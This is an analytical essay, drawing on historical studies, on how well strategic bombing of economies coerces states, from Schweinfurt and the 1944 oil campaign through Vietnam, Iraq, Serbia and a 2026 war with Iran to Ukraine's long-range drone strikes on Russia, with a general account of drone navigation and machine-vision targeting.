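American planners looked for a small industry that many others depended on. Ball bearings seemed ideal, because most machines with moving parts need them and about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 200 bombers there and lost 36. In September, production at Schweinfurt was 35 per cent of its level before the raid. On 14 October they sent 228 bombers and lost 62, or 27 per cent. At that rate a force would have less than a third of its aircraft left after four raids, and the Americans did not return for four months.

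The Germans gave one official priority access to workers and materials and moved machines to scattered sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, and factories drew on their stocks. The machines had also survived much better than the buildings that housed them. Production had returned to its earlier level by autumn 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

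The American economist Mancur Olson later used Schweinfurt to show what was wrong with searching for a single vital industry. Harrison's *Economic Warfare* summarises Olson's conclusion as "there are no essential goods; there are only essential uses". A country that loses half its ball bearings does not lose half its tanks, because it stops using bearings where they matter least and finds other ways to do the jobs that matter most. The damage therefore depends on the value of the least important uses, and very little on the average value of a ball bearing.

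Suppose a country produces 100 units of some material and its army needs 40. An attacker who destroys 50 has halved production, but the army is still fully supplied. If the attacker destroys another 20, the army is 10 units short, a quarter of what it needs. So a campaign can look useless for a long time and then suddenly start to hurt the army.

Something similar happened with nitrogen, which Germany needed for both fertiliser and explosives. Raids on synthetic oil plants, which also made most of the nitrogen, cut nitrogen output from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. Farms had been getting 54 per cent of the supply. The government planned to cut their share to 25 per cent and then gave them nothing. This kept the explosives factories going for several months, so shell production in September made the attacks look like a failure. By the end of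 1944 there was no more nitrogen to take from farms, and the army was filling shells partly with rock salt.

### The oil campaign of 1944

Olson's argument also suggests why oil was a better target than ball bearings. Germany had no large civilian use of aviation fuel that it could still cut. Nearly all of that fuel came from 13 plants that made petrol out of coal. These plants were huge and complicated, so the Germans could not easily break them up and hide the pieces.

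American bombers first attacked the plants on 12 May 1944 and returned on 28 May, but they could not begin the main effort until after the Normandy landings in June. The Survey followed the largest plant, Leuna in eastern Germany, almost day by day. In the table, the output figures cover all of Germany's synthetic plants, and a dash means the Survey's summary gives no figure for that month.

| 1944 | Leuna | All synthetic fuel, tons a month | Synthetic aviation fuel, tons a month |
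|---|---|---|---|
| April | Working normally | 316,000 (average before the attacks) | 175,000 |
| May | Raids on 12 and 28 May; partial production about ten days after the first | – | – |
| June | Partial production from 3 June | 107,000 | – |
| July | 75% of capacity early in the month; raids on 7, 20, 28 and 29 July | – | 30,000 |
| August | Shut; another raid on 24 August | – | – |
| September | Shut; raids on 11, 13 and 28 September | 17,000 | 5,000 |
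| October | Raid on 7 October; restart on 14 October | – | – |
| November | Small raid on 2 November; 28% of capacity by 20 November | – | Some recovery |
| December | More heavy raids, most of them spoiled by bad weather | – | Some recovery |

The time between raids mattered as much as the raids. After the attack of 28 May, the repair crews had almost six weeks and restored Leuna to 75 per cent of capacity. They reached 53 per cent in the 12 days after the 7 July raid, and 35 per cent in the week after the 20 July raid. Repairs also became harder as the damage accumulated. In the autumn the crews needed more than a month to reach 28 per cent, although the bombers made only one small attack in that time.

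Speer's ministry put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairing the oil plants, and he used as many as 350,000 workers to mend, rebuild and disperse them. Several thousand worked at Leuna. The Allies needed 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold Leuna to an average of 9 per cent of its capacity until the end of the war. A Shahed typically carries 50 kilograms of explosive, so delivering the same load would take more than 300,000 drones, though most of the bombs missed and a drone that can find a distillation column needs far less.

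The shortage soon reached the armed forces. From May Germany burned more oil than it produced, and within six months it had used up nearly all its stocks. The air force cut pilot training and ran new engines for half an hour before use instead of two. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it did not have enough fuel for the operation and hoped to capture some from the Allies. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Red Army, but the tanks ran out of petrol and the Russians overran them.

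### Coal and railways

German industry ran on coal, and nearly all the coal travelled by rail or canal. In *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, Mierzejewski (2007) argues that Speer's system of production depended on the German National Railway and that Allied planners were slow to notice. Arthur Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, did not persuade enough of them to bomb the rail and canal links between the mines and the factories until late 1944.

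The German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in the week ending 19 August 1944, before the heavy attacks began. The weekly total fell to 700,000 by late October, 550,000 by 23 December and 214,000 by the week ending 3 March 1945. The Essen railway division, which handled most of the Ruhr's coal, filled 21,400 coal cars a day at the beginning of 1944, 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. Bombers also closed the two canals that carried Ruhr coal north and east. The railways confiscated coal to run their locomotives, but by March some in southern Germany stood idle for lack of it.

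Total output held up through November because factories drew on their stocks, then fell sharply in December. Germany had other problems by then, including the loss of territory, so British investigators tested whether bombing had caused the collapse by comparing 31 railway districts. Traffic fell steeply in the 23 that the Allies attacked and did not fall in the other eight. Harrison and Voth find that arms production fell a month or two after rail traffic did.

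The Survey called the transport campaign "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy", but it also said that the full effects had not been felt at the German front line by the time Allied troops reached it. Military trains had priority over other traffic, so they kept running for months while the rest of the economy stopped.

The Allies never made a comparable attack on Germany's power stations, because they believed the grid could easily switch electricity from one region to another. The Survey concluded that they were wrong. Forty-five large plants accounted for almost 40 per cent of generating capacity, and German officials worried throughout the war that someone would discover how weak the system was.

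### What bombing contributed to victory

After the war, British investigators tried to estimate what Germany would have produced without the bombing, the baseline that Hoffmann prefers, by working out how much every German arms plant could have made in each quarter. Harrison and Voth compare these estimates with actual output and divide the war into three phases. Until early 1943 the bombing caused no visible loss. Over the next year or so, the Allies dropped about 81,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets, and arms output fell short of its potential by about 16 index points a quarter. In the final phase they dropped 285,000 tons a quarter, and the shortfall was 123 points. Three and a half times the tonnage caused nearly eight times the shortfall, as one would expect if Germany had run out of other resources it could sacrifice to protect arms output.

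Harrison and Voth call this a conjecture, and a stronger claim probably isn't justified. A factory with room to build more tanks might not have had enough steel or workers to do so. Solly Zuckerman, who led the British team, was also not a neutral judge of whether bombing railways worked, because he had argued for it during the war.

The effect is smaller in a different British comparison of 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that bombers had mostly spared. Total output was 13.7 per cent lower in the bombed towns, but war production was only 6 per cent lower, because managers had shifted the losses onto civilian goods. This method misses shortages that spread from bombed towns to spared ones, which is the kind of damage Tooze thinks the Ruhr raids did.

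Historians disagree partly because they count different things. Tooze looks at steel and components. Richard Overy, whose work Harrison and Voth draw on, looks at the efficiency Germany lost by scattering its factories to protect them. Phillips O'Brien, whose plan for a Ukrainian air campaign rests on his reading of the Second World War, counts the weapons Germany had to keep at home. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft it built after 1941 were fighters, and from 1942 it had more fighters in the west and over Germany than on the eastern front. Speer recalled that in 1944 air defence took between a fifth and a half of various kinds of output, including heavy ammunition and electronics. None of this shows up as lost production, because Speer's index included anti-aircraft guns along with other guns.

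The attacks on aircraft factories helped by forcing German pilots to come up and fight the long-range American escorts that arrived in strength in early 1944. The planners had not expected this benefit, and the attacks did not reduce the number of fighters Germany built. Tooze calculates that the German air force lost its entire complement of fighter pilots, killed or disabled, in the first five months of that year. On the day of the Normandy landings it made 275 flights in the west, while the Allies made 14,000.

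So bombing did help to win the war. It is harder to say whether its contribution justified the lives lost and the resources used. The British and American air forces lost more than 158,000 men. Britain devoted between 40 and 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces and the United States 35 per cent, though only part of that went to bombing Germany. The same factories could have built landing craft or escort ships, and historians can only guess what those would have achieved.

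### Morale

In the year to July 1941, German bombers killed 41,000 people in Britain. Overy's figures for electricity use, cited by Harrison and Voth, suggest that economic activity in a bombed city usually fell by 10 to 25 per cent and recovered within ten days. Harrison and Voth find little or no evidence that British morale crumbled, but British leaders still expected German morale to break more easily.

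In the summer of 1943, British raids on Hamburg killed tens of thousands of people and destroyed about a third of the city's houses. Speer told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. But no later raid caused the same shock, and Germany fought on for almost two years. The Survey estimated that Allied bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and left 7.5 million homeless.

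In the Survey's interviews, Germans who had been bombed said they had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and most of all wanted the war to end. The interviews don't support the common belief that bombing stiffened German resistance. The Survey thought these people would have voted to end the war well before the surrender if they could have. They kept working because they had to eat and because opposing the regime was dangerous. In 1944 the police arrested about one German in every thousand for a political offence. The Survey also found that the heaviest bombing demoralised people no more than lighter bombing did.

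Newer research finds more effect on behaviour. Harrison and Voth describe a study, co-authored by Voth, that looked for treason trials in 911 German cities. In cities that the Allies bombed at least once, the chance that a resistance group would start operating was 7.6 per cent in a month without bombing and 17.6 per cent in a month with it. This comparison is more convincing than one between bombed and unbombed cities, because big cities were more likely to attract both bombers and dissidents. The same researchers found that successful fighter pilots shot down fewer aircraft after an attack on their home town. Bombing apparently made some Germans resist and others fight less well, but there were never enough of them to threaten the regime.

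### Pilotless bombs and suicide aircraft

The closest precedent for the cheap one-way drone is the German V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with a jet engine, a simple autopilot and about 850 kilograms of explosive. Germany launched roughly 10,000 of them at Britain from June 1944. Fighters, guns and barrage balloons destroyed about 4,000, many others crashed or went astray, and about 2,400, or roughly a quarter, reached London. They killed some 6,000 people and damaged around a million houses.

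The defences improved quickly. That July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, where the guns could fire under radar direction without endangering British fighters, and gave the gunners shells that exploded when they came near a target. By late August the defences stopped most of the V-1s that came within range. In September Allied troops overran the launching sites in northern France, which ended the main attack.

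The V-1 forced Britain and the United States to keep guns and fighters in Britain and to divert bombers to its launching sites. The Survey says the bombing delayed the first launches appreciably. But Britain didn't change its war aims or offer terms. The V-weapons programme as a whole was also expensive for Germany. Harrison and Voth, following O'Brien, estimate that it took as large a share of German resources as the atomic bomb project took of American ones. Much of that went on the V-2 rocket, which cost far more apiece than the V-1.

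The V-1's autopilot was accurate enough to hit London but not a particular building in it, so Germany could use the weapon only to punish a city. Its failure is good evidence about punishing cities with cheap weapons, but much weaker evidence about drones that can hit one unit inside a refinery.

Japan's suicide aircraft had better guidance than the V-1 because they carried pilots. Between October 1944 and the end of the fighting on Okinawa, Japanese pilots flew 2,550 suicide missions against ships, and 475 of them, or 18.6 per cent, hit their target or did damage with a near miss. They sank about 45 vessels, none larger than a small escort carrier. Japanese commanders had ignored their technicians' warning that large ships would need a heavier warhead. The Americans still diverted 2,000 bomber flights to attack the airfields. The Survey thought that a stronger and more concentrated attack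 might have made the United States withdraw or change its plans. If that is right, these accurate one-way weapons came closer than the V-1 to changing an enemy's strategy, and they did so by threatening a military operation.

### The strangling of Japan's trade

Japan imported nearly all its oil, along with much of its food and the raw materials for its steel and aluminium. It had 6 million tons of merchant shipping at the start of the war and added another 4.1 million. The Survey found that 8.9 million tons had been sunk or disabled by the end. Submarines accounted for 54.7 per cent of the loss and mines for only 9.3 per cent, but most of the mines were laid late in the war. In April 1945 American B-29 bombers began laying them in large numbers in Japanese harbours and channels, and they laid 12,054 in all. From then on, mines caused half of the losses.

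Mines were well suited to attacking ships because they could lie in a channel until a ship came, whereas a bomber had to find one. They also drove ships out of shallow water and into the path of submarines. Oil from the south had stopped arriving by April 1945. The average Japanese diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to about 1,680 that summer.

Meanwhile, bombers were burning Japan's cities and wrecking its factories, often to little purpose. They cut oil refining capacity by 83 per cent, but most refineries had no oil to refine. The Survey wrote that Japan's economy was "in large measure being destroyed twice over". It estimated that the blockade alone would have cut war production to 50 to 60 per cent of its peak by August 1945. It also thought the Americans should have attacked the railways sooner. Cutting them completely would have taken 650 B-29 flights with ordinary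 bombs, or about a sixth as many with Azon, an early guided bomb.

Japan surrendered before anyone invaded its home islands, so it is better evidence than Germany that coercion can work. But economic ruin took a long time to affect policy. By February 1944 Rear Admiral Takagi of the naval staff had studied Japan's losses of ships and aircraft and its shrinking imports, and concluded that Japan could not win and should seek a compromise. The war went on for another 18 months, during which Japan lost its fleet and its island bases, and most of its large cities burned. Even after the atomic bomb on Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, three of the six men on the supreme war council still refused to surrender without conditions, and the emperor had to break the deadlock.

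The Survey believed that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. That may be right, but Japan's council was divided, which is a reason for doubt. Because hunger, fire raids and military defeat came at the same time, it is also not possible to clearly credit the surrender to punishment, as Mace does.

### Why Germany fought on without fuel

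In September 1944 Germany's synthetic plants made less than 3 per cent of the aviation fuel they had made in April. The war in Europe lasted another eight months. During that time Germany launched a major offensive, lost its railways and ran out of coal, and its government still did not ask for terms.

Better technology would have prevented many of the earlier disappointments. Crews could not find factories at night, bombs fell wide, and bombers without escorts could not return to Schweinfurt often enough. By late 1944 the Allies had solved most of these problems with navigation aids, long-range fighters and larger numbers of aircraft, and the German economy collapsed. Their other mistakes had more to do with judgement than equipment, and accurate weapons alone would not have prevented them. The Allies misjudged the power grid, were late to recognise the importance of the railways, and shifted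 their attack away from the Ruhr just as the raids there were beginning to work.

But Germany's leaders had political reasons not to concede, even when the economy collapsed. In January 1943 the Allies had announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, which for Hitler and the men around him meant losing power and very likely their lives. Speer made use of the fear of surrender. Tooze quotes notes Speer wrote for a speech by Hitler in June 1944, which warned industrialists that the victors would destroy German industry to get rid of a competitor.

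The people who might have chosen differently could not take control. Officers tried and failed to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, and the regime then gave more power to Himmler and Goebbels. In March 1945 Speer, the armaments minister, reported to Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks, but Hitler kept the army fighting. Speer could not end the war, but he told the Survey that in its last weeks he had sent nitrogen back to the farms, at the expense of ammunition, because he had decided that the war was lost and people would need the next harvest.

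Germany is an extreme case, since few states face a demand as large as unconditional surrender. Ukraine is asking Russia to stop an invasion, and a Russian government could do that and stay in power, so far less damage than Germany suffered might be enough. Russia demands less of Ukraine than the Allies demanded of Germany, but much more than Ukraine demands of Russia.

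## What bombing achieved in later wars

In most later wars the attacker wanted far less than unconditional surrender, yet bombing still failed to coerce more often than it succeeded. There are two statistical studies of the results. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape judged 40 campaigns by whether military pressure made the target accept the attacker's demands and, if so, how much bombing contributed compared with ground or naval forces. By that test, strategic bombing was only "a marginal coercive tool".

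Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, ran a more formal test on attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. They define coercion as a threat to hurt a target unless it meets a demand, and count an attempt as a success if the target complies. *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their tally of 19 successes and 34 failures, a success rate of 36 per cent. Using a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of success while holding the others constant, they found that attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were vulnerable. The vulnerability of its civilians and its type of government made no difference.

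That success rate is almost the same as the 35 per cent that Downes found for all types of compellence, so bombing doesn't seem to be much better or worse than other ways to coerce a state.

Both counts probably understate what the threat of bombing can do. A government that expects to give way has good reason to do so before it is bombed, so attackers mostly bomb the stubborn ones. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president signed the country over to Germany before any bombs fell. If 40 of 100 threatened states gave way at once and 12 of the other 60 gave way under bombing, a study of bombed states would report a success rate of 20 per cent, although 52 of the 100 had given way. A study that defines coercion as a threat can include cases like Prague, but nobody can count the governments that gave way before anyone threatened them openly.

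This bias matters less for Russia and Ukraine. Both have refused to concede despite years of attack, so the right comparison is with other states that refused.

The two studies are also an imprecise guide to economic strikes, because they separate pressure on armed forces from pressure on civilians, and a refinery supplies both groups. Individual wars are more useful because they show what happened after an attacker wrecked a fuel system or a power grid.

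### North Vietnam, 1965–68

President Lyndon Johnson wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. From March 1965 to the end of October 1968, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, American aircraft bombed the North's roads, railways, bridges, fuel depots and few factories. Industry produced only about an eighth of the country's output. North Vietnam had no refinery and imported its fuel, and most of its heavier weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, whose factories the Americans would not bomb.

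The fuel strikes are the closest parallel to Ukraine's campaign. On 29 June 1966 the Americans began attacking the large storage depots around Hanoi and Haiphong. According to the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the war, American intelligence estimated about a month later that the raids had destroyed roughly 70 per cent of the country's large storage capacity. But the North Vietnamese had already been spreading their fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, and imports and truck traffic to the South continued. Scientists who reviewed the bombing for the Pentagon that summer found that it had no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its existing level.

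Attacks on transport had a similar result. Repair crews filled craters and replaced broken bridges with ferries and pontoons. By American estimates, the guerrillas in the South needed only a few dozen tons of outside supplies a day, which a small convoy could carry. The bombing would have had to stop nearly all the traffic to leave them short.

American bombs often missed. Hundreds of flights failed to bring down the railway bridge at Thanh Hoa before a few aircraft with laser-guided bombs wrecked it in May 1972. Guided bombs would have made Rolling Thunder cheaper and saved many aircrew, but destroying North Vietnam's economy still wouldn't have stopped the war. When Hanoi did make concessions in 1972, the bombing had become more accurate, but Hanoi also needed far more fuel and ammunition because it was waging a conventional invasion.

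Russia is a much better target than North Vietnam was, because it refines its own fuel, makes most of its own weapons and pays for the war partly by selling oil. Ukraine resembles North Vietnam in that much of its money and many of its best weapons come from countries that Russia has chosen not to bomb.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had a modern economy that bombing could damage, and its cities depended on electricity. The American-led coalition that wanted Iraq out of Kuwait had stealth aircraft and guided bombs. Colonel John Warden, a US Air Force planner, proposed opening the war with about six days of strikes on Iraq's leadership, communications, electricity and oil, hoping to paralyse Saddam Hussein's government. The coalition adopted much of his target list but added a long attack on the Iraqi army.

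Measured by damage, the attack on Iraq's power grid was one of the most successful economic strikes in history. Cruise missiles scattered carbon fibres over switchyards to short-circuit them, and bombs hit generators and transformers. Baghdad lost power in the first days of the campaign, which began on 17 January 1991. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, estimated that the attacks had put about 88 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity out of use by the end of the war.

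Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait five weeks later. The army had its own generators, and the government could leave civilians to manage without power. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft were attacking the troops themselves. Pape estimates that these strikes killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers, persuaded another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment. In late February Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal, but with conditions that Washington rejected. The ground offensive began on 24 February, and Iraq ordered its forces out soon afterwards.

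Whether this was coercion depends on how one interprets those last few days. Pape credits air power with the decisive role in coercing Iraq to give up Kuwait. Responsible Statecraft's *History tells us coercion through airpower alone won't work*, an article from just before the 2026 war with Iran, attributes the withdrawal to the ground invasion. Neither account credits the blackout. Researchers who include a case like this in a statistical study have to record a single result for it, and with only a few dozen cases, several such choices could change the findings.

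The coalition bombed the power grid accurately and kept most of it shut down, but the government it was trying to coerce did not give in. This is strong evidence against the idea that earlier economic bombing failed only because the bombs missed.

### Serbia, 1999

NATO's war over Kosovo is the best evidence that precise economic strikes can coerce a state. Yugoslavia by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro, and President Slobodan Milosevic's forces were driving the Albanian majority out of Kosovo, a Serbian province. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 and expected a short campaign, but the bombing lasted 78 days. Aircraft destroyed both of Yugoslavia's oil refineries, and on 2 May they dropped carbon fibres that cut power to most of Serbia. Later that month they hit the grid with explosive bombs. On 3 June Milosevic agreed to withdraw from Kosovo and let in an international force.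 NATO had not fought a ground war or lost anyone to enemy fire.

There are at least three explanations for why Milosevic settled. Stephen Hosmer, a RAND analyst, argued in *The Conflict over Kosovo* (2001) that he settled chiefly because the Serbian leadership expected heavier bombing if it rejected the terms. They thought NATO would drop its remaining restraints and destroy the country's power, transport and communications. If Hosmer is right, this was coercion by punishment, and it worked through the threat of further damage rather than the damage already done, much as Schelling would have predicted.

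Pape thinks Milosevic more likely gave in because he feared a ground invasion. NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders, widened supply roads in Albania and called up reserves. The bombing had killed about 500 Serb civilians, few by historical standards, and NATO was hitting new strategic targets less and less often, especially after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Pape cites the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, who said on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan failed. But Milosevic had accepted the terms five days earlier, so the remark is better evidence of a threat to make the Serbs carry out the deal than of why they agreed to it. Counting only new targets also leaves out repeat strikes, such as those on the power grid in late May.

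The third explanation is diplomatic. Milosevic had hoped that Russia would protect Serbia or that NATO would split. Instead, Russia's envoy, Chernomyrdin, came to Belgrade with the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, to present NATO's main terms, and Milosevic no longer had a reason to hold out.

All three pressures peaked within a few weeks of one another, so their effects can't be separated by timing. The economic strikes probably mattered, because Serbia had lost its refineries and much of its electric power, its leaders expected worse, and no foreign army had yet crossed the border. That is not enough to conclude that the strikes would have worked alone.

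All of these pressures were more effective because NATO's demand was limited. Milosevic had to give up control of one province, which remained legally part of Yugoslavia, and NATO dropped its earlier demand that its troops have free movement through the rest of the country. Conceding was painful, but the state survived it and Milosevic stayed in office for another sixteen months.

Serbia also could not seriously hurt the countries bombing it, and no ally was willing to rearm it. Precise strikes on an economy should work best against a small, isolated state that is asked to give up something less than its independence. Russia and Ukraine should both be harder to coerce. Russia can sell its oil to China and India, hit back at Ukraine with heavier weapons and threaten nuclear escalation. Ukraine has wealthy backers and faces much greater demands than Milosevic, who had to give up Kosovo. A Ukrainian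 demand for a ceasefire along the existing front would be closer to Serbia's case, since the Russian government could accept it without losing any land it holds.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, using newer weapons against a larger country. The American demands kept changing. Before the war, Washington wanted Iran to dismantle its uranium enrichment programme. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) lists the military objectives officials gave once the bombing began, including destroying Iran's missiles and navy and ending its support for armed groups abroad. President Donald Trump also urged Iranians to overthrow their government, and on 6 March he demanded "unconditional surrender". Later that month the United States sent a 15-point proposal offering relief from sanctions if Iran ended its nuclear programme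 and limited its missiles, but Iran rejected it.

The attackers had excellent weapons and intelligence. Their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with other senior officials. By 28 March the American military said it had struck more than 11,000 targets. The campaign also included cheap drones. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that the first wave was the combat debut of LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136.

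Most of the early targets were military or political, but economic targets became more important as the war went on. In early April American aircraft collapsed a major bridge outside Tehran. Israel bombed petrochemical plants and said it had taken 85 per cent of Iran's petrochemical exports offline. American forces struck Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Trump threatened to destroy every power station in the country unless Iran made a deal and reopened the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed to most shipping. On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". That evening the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire.

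This is the best evidence from the war that threatening an economy can work, but it is fairly weak. Iran promised to reopen a strait it had closed in retaliation for the bombing, so at most the threat persuaded it to undo its own response. Trump accepted Iran's ten-point plan as a basis for negotiation, and Iran claimed victory. By 9 April Iran was again stopping ships, citing Israel's attacks on Lebanon. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* found that by 13 May the talks had produced no comprehensive agreement on the nuclear programme, the missiles or the other issues over which the United States had gone to war.

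On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that went further. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran repeated its promise never to build or buy nuclear weapons and agreed that the two sides would settle what to do with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under international supervision. The memorandum left enrichment itself, the main issue before the war, to a final deal to be negotiated within 60 days. A few days later, Vice President JD Vance claimed that Iran had also agreed to let nuclear inspectors return, according to Xinhua's *Vance says U.S.-Iran talks at Buergenstock lay "foundation" for final peace deal* (2026).

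Iran gained a lot in exchange. It could resume exporting oil at once, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026), and the United States agreed to lift the blockade within 30 days. The memorandum envisaged an end to all sanctions, but AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the United States would only waive them in the meantime. Under Iran's version, published in Xinhua's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), ships would have free passage through the strait for only 60 days. Before the signing, Iran's state news agency had insisted that nothing in the text would create a new nuclear commitment, according to Xinhua's *Nuclear talks between Iran, U.S. to be held within 60-day period* (2026).

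Diluting the uranium would have been a real, though partial, concession. But it came ten weeks after the main bombing campaign had stopped, while a blockade was costing Iran its oil income and the closed strait was raising fuel prices for American voters. The memorandum reflects the economic pressure each side was putting on the other.

It lasted about three weeks. In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after attacks on three more ships, and Pakistan Today's *Iran withdraws from Islamabad MoU, vows to defend every inch* (2026) reported a week later that Iran no longer considered itself bound by the memorandum, which formally expired in August. The Congressional Research Service found that by September the two countries were again trading limited strikes. In late October Iran rejected a Qatari peace plan and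 said its nuclear policy would not change. A few days later it rejected an American counterproposal. In early December the blockade was still in force, Iran was still attacking tankers, and the two sides had no agreement on enrichment or missiles.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt concludes that the strikes did immense damage but didn't coerce Iran, because its decentralised leadership adapted quickly to Khamenei's death. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes his explanation of why further bombing had so little leverage: "The coercer can only promise more of what it has already done", which Iran had just shown it could survive. In the second week of the war, Pape (2026) had warned in *Why Escalation Favors Iran* that expanding the war would probably backfire.

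Small Wars Journal also describes Lance Gordon's more favourable view that the strikes have limited Iran's regional power indefinitely, much as the West contained Iraq after 1991. He may be right, but his argument is about wearing Iran down rather than coercing it. The evidence for his view is mixed, since a leaked American intelligence report estimated in April that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its missiles and launchers.

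The bombing of Iran was clearly accurate enough. The attackers' demands better explain why it failed to coerce the government. The attackers had just killed Iran's leader, and the American president had told Iranians to rebel, so the government could not count on surviving if it gave in. Its position was closer to Germany's in 1944 than to Serbia's in 1999. Unlike Serbia, Iran could also hit back, with drones and mines that cost very little compared with the value of the trade they stopped.

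### Accurate campaigns and long ones

Economic bombing failed to coerce Iraq and Iran even though it was accurate, so inaccuracy is unlikely to explain why such bombing fails. A better argument for expecting more from drones is that all the accurate campaigns have been short. The air war against Iraq lasted six weeks, the one against Serbia eleven, and the main bombing of Iran less than six. Rolling Thunder lasted more than three and a half years, but most of its bombs missed.

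The length of a bombing campaign could matter a good deal. Germany cut the supply of nitrogen to its farms before its army ran short of explosives, and a state that can do without a power grid for six weeks may not manage for three years. Limited stocks of expensive guided weapons make a long campaign hard to sustain. By August 2026 the United States had used nearly half its Tomahawk cruise missiles on Iran. An attacker that builds a hundred drones a day can keep going much longer, and no earlier campaign combined that endurance with the ability to target a single unit in a refinery.

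Ukraine's own experience suggests, though, that even a prolonged bombing campaign may not force a state to concede. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid are now in their fifth winter, and Kyiv has not accepted Moscow's terms.

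## What low price and AI guidance change, and how defences respond

Low price has changed long-range bombing more than AI guidance has. In 1943 the Americans stopped raiding Schweinfurt for months after losing about a quarter of the attacking force in a day. Ukraine loses about 90 per cent of the FP-1 drones it launches but keeps launching them, because they carry no crews and a factory can replace them within days. AI guidance helps a drone navigate despite jamming and hit the right part of a plant, but the FP-1, Ukraine's main long-range drone, seems to navigate mainly by older methods. Both sides have adapted their defences within months, so neither has kept a cost advantage for long.

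### What the software does

A drone flying 1,000 kilometres has to keep track of its position for hours. Inertial sensors measure its turns and changes of speed, and a computer adds these up to estimate where it is. Small errors accumulate, and if they came to 1 per cent of the distance flown, the drone would end up 10 kilometres from where it should be. Signals from navigation satellites correct the estimate, but they are very weak by the time they reach the drone, so a defender can drown them out with noise (jamming) or send imitations that lead the drone astray (spoofing).

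Image matching lets a drone find its position without receiving a signal. The drone carries a camera and stored aerial images, and its software compares the view below with those images, looking for matching features such as a bend in a river. Each match fixes the drone's position and removes the error that has built up since the last one. American cruise missiles used a form of this in the 1991 Gulf War, but it was expensive. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what one cost in 1980, and describes a similarly steep fall in the prices of other sensors and computing. Image matching works badly over open water, when cloud or darkness hides the ground, and when snow changes how the ground looks.

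The software can also recognise the target on approach. An error of 50 metres hardly matters when the target is a field of oil tanks, but it can be enough to miss a distillation unit. Software trained on pictures can find the object that people chose before launch and steer the drone towards it, even if jamming has cut off every signal. A human operator watching the drone's video could do the same, but would need a radio link hundreds of kilometres long, which the defender can jam.

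This autonomy is narrow, since the drone only has to find one known object, which is much easier than surveying a city and deciding what is worth hitting. Davis notes that most drones leave heavy image analysis to a computer on the ground, because a powerful processor would soon drain the battery. A drone deep inside Russia may be out of contact and have to do all its processing on board, though its engine can supply more power than a small battery.

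### Software, numbers or broken air defences

The clearest reports of AI guidance in a long-range drone concern Ukraine's Lyutyi. It uses machine vision to home in on its target and reportedly navigates in a way that resists spoofing, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine flew drones almost to the Urals*. In February 2026, drones that looked like Lyutyis hit a refinery at Ukhta, about 1,700 kilometres from Ukraine.

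The FP-1 seems to be simpler. The Wikipedia article *Fire Point FP-1* describes inertial and satellite navigation with protection against jamming. Its maker, Fire Point, accounts for around 60 per cent of Ukraine's deep-strike missions, according to Rozouvan's interview with its chief executive, *Fire Point's FP-1, FP-2, FP-5 UAVs used in near daily strikes*. Fire Point may have added image matching without advertising it. If it hasn't, most of Ukraine's campaign has not depended on AI guidance.

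The best-documented improvements to Russia's Shaheds do not make them autonomous either. Some carry satellite-navigation antennas with eight or twelve elements, which help to filter out jamming. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russia has also fitted Shaheds and the cheaper Gerbera drones with cameras and radio control, so that a person can steer them towards moving targets not far behind the front.

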